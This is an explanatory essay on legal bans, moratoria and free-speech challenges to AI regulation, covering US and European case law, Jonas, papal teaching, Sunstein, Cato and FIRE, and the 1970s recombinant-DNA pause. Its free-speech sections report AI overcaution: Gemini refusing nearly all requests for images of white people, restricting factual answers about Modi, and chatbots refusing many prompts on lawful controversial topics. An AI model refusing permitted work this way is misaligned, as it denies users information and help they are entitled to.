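# Legal limits on the most dangerous AI applications: bans, moratoria and the charge of censorship

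## What counts as a ban, a moratorium and censorship

Legal limits on artificial intelligence forbid some use of the technology, forbid building some kind of system, or delay either one. The European Union has outlawed a list of AI practices. Minnesota has banned nudification tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic fake nude, and the AI company xAI has challenged that law in court on free-speech grounds. Some American legislators want to go much further and forbid work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters call such limits responsible, while opponents call some of them censorship and argue that others cannot work or would do more harm than good.

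Part of this dispute is about words. People use "ban" for rules that leave the technology legal, and "moratorium" for two nearly opposite policies. "Censorship" ordinarily means that an authority suppresses expression because of its content, but a US judge ruling on an AI law will ask several narrower questions rather than whether the law is censorship. The answers often depend on drafting details that people overlook in the public debate.

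### The kinds of limit

A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity with no set end date. An AI ban can apply to use or to development. A use ban forbids one application and leaves the underlying model legal. For example, a city can forbid its police to run face recognition while the vendor still sells the software elsewhere. A development ban forbids anyone to build, train or possess a kind of system, whatever they mean to do with it. The same general-purpose model can draft a school essay and a forged medical certificate. A use ban can forbid only the forgery, while a development ban on the model would also prevent its use for the essay. But a use ban deters only people who fear getting caught, and it offers little protection against a system that would be dangerous in anybody's hands.

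A moratorium, or pause, is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A six-month halt is a delay, but a halt until scientists agree that a system is safe might never end, and would then have nearly the same effect as a ban.

Licensing requires official permission before an activity begins. Liability lets a company release any product it likes, but makes it pay if a court later finds that the product injured someone. These types overlap in practice. A licensing scheme amounts to a ban if nobody can obtain a licence, and a ban that allows exemptions can work much like licensing.

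In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a halt on regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have frozen state AI laws for ten years. Duffy reported for CNN, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, that the Senate's version would have effectively stopped states from enforcing many existing and proposed laws, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people). Duffy also reported that Senate Republicans had tied compliance to federal money for internet infrastructure. Some technology executives wanted a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws. The Republicans who broke with their party argued that the freeze would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate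 strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from ten years to five and exempted certain laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that the compromise collapsed during the final round of votes. Blackburn then joined the amendment to delete the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Maria Cantwell, the amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". A person who opposed "the AI moratorium" in 2025 may well have wanted more limits on AI, so readers have to check whether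 the phrase refers to a halt on AI development or on state regulation.

### One danger, three rules

A government can forbid fake sexual images, the tools that make them, or the models inside those tools, and much depends on which it chooses.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish an intimate image of someone without that person's consent, whether the image is a real photograph or a "digital forgery". Websites and apps must also remove such an image when the person in it asks, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. The Act does not ban the software or the model used to make a forgery, or the making of an image that is never shown to anyone. Prosecutors must wait until someone publishes the image or threatens to, and platforms can remove it only after it has been posted.

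According to the government's summary, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply nudification tools, and requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Because the offence concerns the tool, prosecutors don't need to identify a victim or produce an image, but the definition of the tool matters more. Many general image models could generate a fake nude from a photograph if their safety filters failed, and a badly drafted definition would either cover all of them or let every app escape by calling itself a photo editor.

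The same Act also covers AI models built to produce the gravest material. Section 72 creates an offence concerning child sexual abuse image-generators, which applies to both individuals and companies, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes. Possession is enough, so someone who has retrained an image model for this purpose can commit the crime before the model has produced an image. Without an exemption, a safety researcher testing whether a model can generate abuse images would also break the law. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power that addresses this problem by allowing the Secretary of State to let suitable organisations possess generators for purposes such as testing. The official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* labels section 72 "prospective", meaning that Parliament has enacted it but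 it still awaits a commencement order.

Only the rule on generators of abuse images is plainly a development ban, and it does not cover image models in general. The rule on nudification tools is harder to classify because it is a development ban for the person who builds the app but a use ban for the company that trained the underlying model.

Applying the law earlier, to possessing a model rather than publishing a picture, prevents more harm but puts more lawful activity at risk. It also changes the free-speech question, since publishing a picture is clearly expression but somebody would first have to show that a law about possessing a model affects expression at all.

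### How American courts test a speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts have developed a sequence of questions for applying that phrase.

A judge first asks whether the law affects expression. A building code does not, even though a newspaper may need a permit for its printing plant. Such laws face only "rational basis" review, under which the government has to show a reasonable link between the rule and a legitimate aim, and it nearly always can.

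If the law affects expression, the judge asks whether it is content-based. A law is content-based if its text singles out speech by subject or message, or if its text looks neutral but the government's reason for it depends on what people are saying. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few survive, because the government must prove a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral laws that burden speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

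A few old categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and sexual images of real children, fall largely outside First Amendment protection. These categories are strictly limited. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, because no real child was involved in making them. The ruling has become more important now that AI can generate such images.

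A prior restraint is an official order or permission system that stops expression before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, even when the government could punish the same words afterwards.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court went through most of this sequence and upheld a ban. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, and a group of them sued alongside the company.

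The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. The law regulated who may own a company, and the challengers could cite no case that treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But a sale within the deadline was commercially impossible, so the law would in effect shut down a platform where millions of people spoke. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied.

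The TikTok law was content-neutral. It did not mention any topic or opinion, and it would have applied to TikTok no matter what videos the platform carried. The government's main reason for the law was also unrelated to content. The government wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, which could include their locations, phone contacts and private messages.

That led to intermediate scrutiny, which affected how the Court treated the milder measures TikTok had proposed. These included disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement that it had already negotiated with officials at length. Under strict scrutiny, a law usually fails if a milder measure would work just as well, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the mildest option. The justices also deferred to Congress's judgement about what China might do in future. It helped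 that TikTok could stay if ByteDance gave up control of it, and the Court called the law a "conditional ban" for that reason. Still, the choice of test may not have decided the case, because the appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and had upheld the law anyway.

The government's other reason, the fear that China would secretly adjust what Americans saw, was the weakest part of its case because it comes much closer to a worry about content. The Supreme Court avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch was glad that the other justices had not endorsed this reason, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about calling the law neutral.

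It seems fairly clear from the ruling that a government has a much stronger case for banning an AI system because of the data it gathers or the computers it can break into than because the government dislikes the system's output. But the Court called its holding narrow and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

The government won in court, but TikTok went dark only briefly, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes. After taking office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for the time being.

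### Licences, prior restraint and computer code

AI systems are software, so whether the First Amendment covers a development ban depends partly on whether software is speech. People usually cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) on that question, a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court on the West Coast.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for the program, the academic paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. It later relented on the paper. "Export" included posting the code on the internet, where foreigners might read it. Under the version of the rules the appeals court reviewed, a programmer could print encryption code in a book without a licence but could not hand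 over the same code on a floppy disk.

The judges sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. Their argument rested on source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C. Another program must translate that text into machine instructions before a computer can run it, but other programmers can read it. Cryptographers use it to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code is different because it makes a machine do something. The majority did not accept that a little "direct functionality" removes protection from the rest of the text.

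Since the code was expression, the licence was a prior restraint, and the judges tested it against three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision. Any delay must be brief and have a fixed limit. The applicant must have quick access to a court. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The export rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, after which no deadline applied, and no court could review the final decision.

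The Ninth Circuit's ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not rule out all government control of encryption software, and it wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." A licensing system with short deadlines, clear criteria and judicial review might have been upheld. The dissenting judge, T. G. Nelson, thought that even this narrow ruling went too far. He argued that nearly everyone who obtains encryption code wants to encrypt things and only a few specialists want to read it, so exporting it is more like shipping a tool than handing out a leaflet.

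The opinion is also not binding precedent for the claim that code is speech. On 30 September 1999, the court withdrew it in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules a few months later, before that panel had ruled.

Two later rulings by other appeals courts are more reliable precedents. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and so reversed the Ohio decision Nelson had relied on. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it communicated.

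How this applies to AI models is uncertain. A trained model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody reads to learn an idea. Under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, they look closer to machine instructions than to source code. Another argument concerns the training data. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 call for a pause, holds that the First Amendment protects the receipt of information and so may give a company the right to train a model on data it obtained lawfully. The commentary calls this argument good but untested. The argument would also have to overcome the point that made the justices hesitate in *TikTok*, since a cap on the computing used in training does not restrict what anyone may read or say.

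### Speech, conduct and *Chiles v. Salazar*

A legislature can try to avoid all these tests by declaring that its law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court made that approach much harder in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts ruled for the state, reasoning that therapy is a treatment, that treatment is professional conduct, and that the law therefore had to pass only rational basis review.

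On 31 March 2026 eight of the nine justices disagreed. In their view, the law regulated speech in this case because Chiles did nothing but speak, whatever Colorado called the law and even though it mostly covered conduct in other situations. The majority accepted that the government may restrict speech as a by-product of regulating conduct, but only in two situations, and found that neither applied to Colorado's law. One is when the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, as when someone promotes the sale of contraband. The other is when the rule has nothing to do with the message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires can be applied to a man who burns a flag in protest, because it would apply equally if he were burning leaves.

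Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let a counsellor support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to move the other way. American courts treat viewpoint discrimination as worse than an ordinary content-based rule and almost never allow it. The majority wrote that in such cases the law "censors speech based on viewpoint", which is about as close as US law comes to a legal definition of censorship. The justices nevertheless left the ban on physical methods in place, and they sent the case back to the lower courts instead of striking the statute down themselves.

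Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had overlooked the context. Chiles was treating minors under a state licence, and states have long decided which treatments licensed professionals may offer.

Colorado had tried to defend its ban by comparing it to licensing and malpractice suits, but the majority distinguished it from both. It found that licensing has traditionally tested a professional's qualifications, not opinions. A malpractice suit succeeds only if the patient proves that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves speakers some room. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, liability after harm will be the easiest limit to defend, and a ban on particular statements will be the hardest.

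NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reads the decision as a victory over AI regulation too. It says legislatures can no longer bar AI systems from making certain recommendations by calling the ban a rule about "business conduct". NetChoice is right that the label will not save a law, but the rest of its reading goes beyond the case, which concerned a person talking and a law that favoured one side of a debate. The Supreme Court did not consider whether a machine's output is anyone's speech. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". Many AI rules are of that type.

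### The European test

In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. Its second paragraph lets a state limit that freedom only on listed grounds, including public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health or morals, and the rights of others. The limit must also have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights takes to mean that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies a similar test to EU legislation.

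European judges weigh how much a law restricts against how much it achieves, rather than first sorting it into a category that largely decides the outcome. They also give national authorities some leeway, called the "margin of appreciation", which is wide on morals and narrow on political debate. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights said that free expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but it upheld the seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, even though the same book was on sale in other European countries.

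American and European law differ most on laws that target a viewpoint. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint from a regional politician convicted in Germany for a speech denying the Holocaust. An American court would almost certainly have thrown out such a conviction. Permission systems are also easier to defend in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and the Strasbourg court examines prior restraints with particular care but does not forbid them outright.

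A European government can concede that an AI ban restricts expression and still expect to win in court if it can show that no milder measure would have worked. American lawyers defending the same ban would focus mainly on showing that it does not regulate expression.

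## The argument that limits on technology are a responsibility

American and European courts both ask a government to justify restricting expression. One reason for limiting AI is that people who could cause irreversible damage have a duty to hold back before anyone can prove the damage will happen. The philosopher Hans Jonas and several popes have defended versions of that claim. Critics reply that caution also harms people, and that a government responsible for preventing harm from AI will end up deciding what AI may say.

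### Jonas on power and fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), Hans Jonas wrote about nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering, but his argument applies to any technology that is powerful enough. He argued that older moral rules assumed people's actions mainly affect others who live nearby, and fairly soon. In his view, modern technology can affect people born centuries later, and many small acts can add up to a change that nobody chose and nobody can undo. In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, Tiarsmith infers that if human actions have wider effects, ethics has to cover those effects too.

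Another argument is that power over someone creates a duty to them. The model is a parent, who owes a newborn care simply because its life depends on them, even though it cannot bargain or repay anything. Future generations are in much the same position, since they cannot vote or sue, and people alive now may settle whether they exist at all. Jonas therefore proposed a rule, quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004), that the effects of an action should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Bare survival would not satisfy this rule, because the life that continues must be "genuine".

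Jonas based the duty on metaphysics, not religion. He held that a world containing beings with purposes is better than one without them, so there ought to be people in the future. Many philosophers would reject that step, but a reader who rejects it can still accept most of what follows if they think people alive today owe something to those who come later.

The most contested premise concerns uncertainty. Jonas thought that technical power grows faster than the ability to predict its consequences, and that when forecasts about grave matters conflict, the bad forecast deserves more weight than the good one. Technology makes large jumps, unlike evolution, which proceeds by small steps and can survive its errors, and an economy that depends on a new technology cannot easily go back. Jonas also held that a person may gamble his own savings, and perhaps even his own life, but has no right to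 gamble the existence of humanity. He thought the hope of a better life could never justify that bet, and only the threat of a comparable evil might.

Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear". He thought that people often discover what they value only when they see it under threat, so they should make an effort to imagine distant disasters. He even said that they "ought" to be afraid for future generations. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that this demand goes beyond saying that fear would be fitting, useful or virtuous. A legislator needs to accept only the weaker claim that somebody should look for the ways a technology could go badly wrong before it spreads.

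*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. That seems right when people heeded the warning. But a good outcome alone can't show whether the precaution was necessary, since it could also follow a mistaken warning. A law that rests on this reasoning needs some independent evidence of danger, or at least a date on which legislators must reconsider the question.

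The book's politics are harder to defend. Jonas doubted that democracies would make sacrifices for people not yet born. He considered whether a well-meaning autocracy would do better, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie". Sympathetic readers take these passages as a warning about the harsh measures that will follow if people fail to restrain themselves. Even on that reading, rulers who accept a duty to prevent disaster could easily conclude that they also have a duty to manage what people hear.

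### The Catholic case

*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter setting out Church teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The signing date was almost certainly deliberate, since Leo XIV had told the cardinals in May 2025 that he took his name mainly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and that AI belonged to another industrial revolution.

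The older letter made the case for legal limits on a new economy. Leo XIII complained that a few very rich men had laid a yoke on the labouring poor that was little better than slavery (paragraph 3). He wrote that public authority must step in when a group suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, but that the law must go no further than the remedy requires (paragraph 36). That limit is close to the proportionality test that European judges now apply.

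Pope Francis extended the argument to technology in *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical mainly about the environment. He wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology give those with the knowledge and money to use them a "dominance" over everyone else (paragraph 104). He wanted people to "slow down", though not to return to the Stone Age (paragraph 114). He asked for impact assessments that start when a project does and are free of economic and political pressure (paragraph 183). Where the evidence points to serious and irreversible damage, he wanted the project halted or changed even without conclusive proof, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead (paragraph 186). In a message for 1 January 2024, he also called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

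The popes' argument, unlike Jonas's, doesn't depend on a threat to humanity's survival. It covers a worker whom an employer mistreats today, and it fits rules on particular uses of AI at least as well as a halt to development. It also makes the distribution of power a problem in its own right. Leo XIII's complaint would still apply if three companies controlled a perfectly safe technology, though Jonas's argument would offer little reason to object.

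### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked this kind of reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein argued that the principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side, whereas most critics complain that it is too cautious. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays good ones, and some patients die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. An official who must avoid every step that might do serious harm can therefore neither permit the technology nor forbid it.

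Sunstein thought the precautionary principle appears to work only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They think a disaster is more likely if it comes easily to mind. They mind a loss more than missing out on a gain, and once frightened, they tend to stop asking how probable the bad outcome is. This directly challenges Jonas, who wanted people to cultivate the fear that Sunstein blames for their mistakes.

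In the case of AI, the overlooked risks include late diagnoses. Jacob Mchangama, who directs a free-speech think tank, mentions in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, that a Harvard Medical School chatbot can help diagnose cancers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-year halt delays a medical system that would save 1,000 lives a year, leading to 5,000 deaths. If the disaster the halt is meant to prevent would kill ten million people, the halt has to lower the chance of that disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points to save lives on balance. An effective halt could easily do that, but one that merely moves the research to another country could not.

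Sunstein and Jonas are closer on the worst cases than this suggests. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophe when nobody can assign sensible probabilities, as long as governments also weigh the precautions' own costs and risks. Jonas allowed large gambles to escape a terrible evil, so his rule is much less decisive when a technology could provide cures as well as make life more comfortable. They mainly disagree about how much evidence of catastrophe a government needs before it acts. Sunstein's argument is much stronger for ordinary harms, such as fraud or a biased hiring tool, where society can learn from its mistakes.

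### AI as a means of expression

Unlike Sunstein's objection, which would apply equally to a ban on a pesticide, the free-speech objection is specific to technologies that people use to speak and learn. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made it at length. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) starts from the premise that generative AI gives people cheap and capable tools for expressing themselves. An activist with no money can use it to translate a speech or illustrate a pamphlet. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) places AI in the same line of technologies as the printing press, the camera and the internet.

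The Brookings commentary invoked the right to receive information on behalf of companies that train models. In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, another think tank, extends that right to people who read a chatbot's answers. On this view, the objection holds even if a machine has no speech rights of its own, because the person reading the answer does.

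Inserra describes two ways in which regulation can damage expression. It can do so indirectly, because licences, audits and liability cost money that large companies can afford and newcomers often cannot. With fewer companies, there are fewer AI systems with different attitudes to controversial subjects, and users are left with whatever the incumbents allow. Regulation can also damage expression directly, as when officials ask developers to prevent "misinformation" or "hate speech", or to align their models with human values. Inserra asks whose values those are and who decides.

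His main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 refused almost all requests for pictures of white people, including historically accurate ones. Inserra thinks Google had every right to sell a biased product. Unhappy customers could switch to a rival within minutes, which is easier than leaving a social network where all their friends are. But he was bothered that Google's research on Gemini cited as authorities President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. A government can shape a model's output without issuing an order if companies start treating official statements as the standard for responsible behaviour.

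He instead favours "permissionless innovation", drawing on Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Under this approach, people may try out a new technology without asking first, and the government enforces existing law, including fraud law against swindlers who use AI, supports voluntary standards and teaches the public to recognise abuse. Thierer objected to Biden's order on the same grounds, warning that it threatened to put AI in a "regulatory cage". Both men put the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop the technology, which is the reverse of the presumption in *Laudato si'*.

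The political part of Cato's argument may also be its best. In April 2026 xAI was suing Colorado over a law on AI and discrimination, claiming that the law would silence speech that conflicts with the state's view. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026), Inserra warned that if such a law stands, conservative states can easily pass one with a different list of things AI must not generate. President Trump had already done something similar in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of neutrality. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of those models. It applied only to government purchases, but it shows how quickly the power to define trustworthy AI can pass to people with different politics.

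Even so, Inserra accepts that AI companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons, and that autonomous military technology may justify "extreme caution". His own list of what AI can do includes analysing genetic sequences and operating heavy machinery, neither of which is speech, so a rule about AI is not necessarily a rule about speech. He also overstates what Biden's order did. It used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing war supplies, mainly to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and it did not regulate which opinions a chatbot could express. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

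### What the public wants

Public opinion is an awkward subject for the free-speech side. The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that Mchangama directs, commissioned a survey by YouGov and its partners in 33 countries in October 2024. The journalist Angele Latham reported that it reached over 52,000 people. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports that respondents strongly supported free speech in the abstract, but were less supportive of speech that offends minorities, religion or the flag.

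Support dropped further when the offensive material came from AI. Mchangama reports for FIRE that fewer than half of respondents in every country accepted AI content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and that no more than 38% in any country approved of deepfakes of politicians. Everywhere except Taiwan, the most popular option was regulation by governments and technology companies together. Reason's *Survey* (2025) puts Americans' tolerance for sensitive AI content such as political deepfakes at 21.5%, and their support for government regulation of AI-generated speech at 53%. Mchangama told Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but that far fewer would allow them to do it with AI.

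It is hard to find a principle behind that last result. A cartoon of a burning flag insults the flag equally whether someone drew it or generated it with AI. Respondents may have been thinking of volume or deception, or they may just dislike AI. The survey questions were about offensive content and fakes, so the results don't show whether people want to stop companies from training dangerous models. A majority also couldn't settle the free-speech question, since speech protections exist largely for people the majority would like to silence.

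The public wants these limits but also worries about the power they would grant. In a January 2026 poll by FIRE (2026), 72% of Americans were concerned that laws restricting AI content could be used to suppress criticism of elected officials, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. These figures may be a little high, because FIRE campaigns against such laws and its question described a frightening outcome. Still, it is consistent to want rules against fake videos and to worry about who will enforce them.

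Mchangama describes the choice as one between "User Empowerment", which punishes people who misuse AI, and "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks content before anyone creates it. This framing works well for political satire but badly for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, because punishment would come too late to prevent deaths, and the user might be among the dead.

### Good motives and heavy burdens

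Supporters of a limit often answer the charge of censorship by pointing to the harm they want to prevent, but censors have usually believed that they were preventing harm too. Three years before he defended factory workers, Leo XIII wrote in the encyclical *Libertas* (1888) that "lying opinions" should be "diligently repressed by public authority" because they corrupt people and ruin the state (paragraph 23). He meant to protect people, but this was still censorship, since officials would have suppressed opinions for being wrong. The Church kept an index of forbidden books until 1966. The harm from AI may be real. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, describes the damage from AI-generated pornography and political misinformation as widely documented, and notes that states across the political spectrum have passed laws in response. But a federal court in California found, in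 a passage that FIRE quotes, that even a "well-founded fear" of manipulated media does not entitle legislators to suppress parody and satire.

A law can burden a tool of speech without being censorship. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the Associated Press, a news agency, reinstate an editor it had fired for union activity. The labour law behind the order burdened the agency, but it applied to employers generally and left the agency free to publish what it liked. In 1983, by contrast, the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of large newspapers. The justices found no sign that Minnesota had meant to punish anyone, but they objected that a special tax on a few publishers gives the state a way to pressure them, even if it never does so.

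Most AI rules fall between these two cases. They single out a technology, as the ink tax did, but the technology is used for far more than publishing. That weakens Inserra's argument about the cost of compliance. To show that an audit requirement suppresses expression, he would need to show that it keeps out developers who would have let users say more, and his paper gives no example of this. Chatbots have in fact become less restrictive, as he would like. Mchangama's group put 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics to leading chatbots in 2024, and they refused more than 40%. When the group repeated the test a year later, they refused about 25%.

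### Questions that separate regulation from censorship

Neither the motive nor the burden settles the matter, so the most useful test is whether a rule targets an act or a message. A law against using a cloned voice to empty somebody's bank account targets theft, and the thief's words matter only as a means to it. A law against AI content that "undermines trust in institutions" would target a message. Colorado's law was closer to the first kind than Cato's description suggests, because it largely concerned discrimination in decisions on things like jobs, loans and housing. xAI could reply, however, that complying meant changing how a model answers.

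Instructions for making a weapon are the hard case, because they are information and a rule against them is a rule about content. But the rule applies whatever the author thinks, and the danger lies in what a reader could do by following the steps. A ban on instructions for enhancing a virus, for example, applies equally to a communist and a libertarian. It matters a great deal whether a rule favours a viewpoint. China's requirement that AI models conform to "socialist core values", noted by The Future of Free Speech, does so however it is drafted. Supporters of a rule can use Cato's point about the next government as a test, by imagining their opponents enforcing the rule and considering whether they would still support it.

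Who decides what to prohibit also matters. A legislature can define an offence narrowly and leave a court to apply it, or it can tell an agency to prevent "harmful" outputs, in which case the rule is in practice whatever the agency's officials consider harmful that year. The Future of Free Speech finds this problem in India, where vague rules and the fear of enforcement produce informal censorship without anyone forbidding a particular statement. Jonas's argument makes the danger worse, because officials who believe they are preventing a catastrophe will tend to ask for wide discretion and secrecy. Sometimes they will need both, for example when explaining a decision would reveal how to build a weapon.

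Finally, a developer who receives a written refusal with reasons can challenge it in court, whereas informal pressure produces no decision to challenge. After Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist, the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law. According to FIRE, Google then restricted Gemini's ability to give even factual answers about Modi for much of 2024. A formal ban would at least have given Google an order to challenge and let Indian users find out why the answers had stopped.

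## Two research moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Two moratoria, neither of them a ban, halted some biological research before anyone could prove harm. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous. People who want to pause AI development cite the first case as proof that a pause can work. Their opponents reply that the feared disasters never came, or that the second pause dragged on and settled little.

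### The Berg letter

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and have a bacterium copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They usually inserted the foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which worried people because it lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene added in a laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, and nobody knew how likely that was.

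Scientists at a 1973 conference took the problem to the National Academy of Sciences, and a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg replied in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 covered making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, when the strain did not already have it. It also covered combinations of resistance, not found in nature, to antibiotics that doctors use. Type 2 covered joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

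The committee did not ask scientists to stop joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but it wrote that such work "should not be undertaken lightly" because animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. It also admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. Meanwhile, the committee wanted an international meeting and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

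The request had no legal force. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but the moratorium was "universally observed". It probably helped that four of the eleven signatories were giving up work in which they had a head start, since the letter cited their experiments as examples of the new technique.

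### Asilomar and graded containment

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

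They set out four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a rule against eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, exit showers, and safety cabinets that burned or filtered their exhaust air. Joining animal-virus genes to bacterial plasmids, which the 1974 letter had put on hold, could resume at the moderate level, usually with a host and plasmid that could multiply very little outside the laboratory.

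The weakened hosts would reduce the danger when scientists broke a rule or tore a glove, because an escaped bacterium does much less harm if it soon dies. The meeting's participants thought such strains could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", though they wanted researchers to test the strains rigorously before relying on them. They still deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

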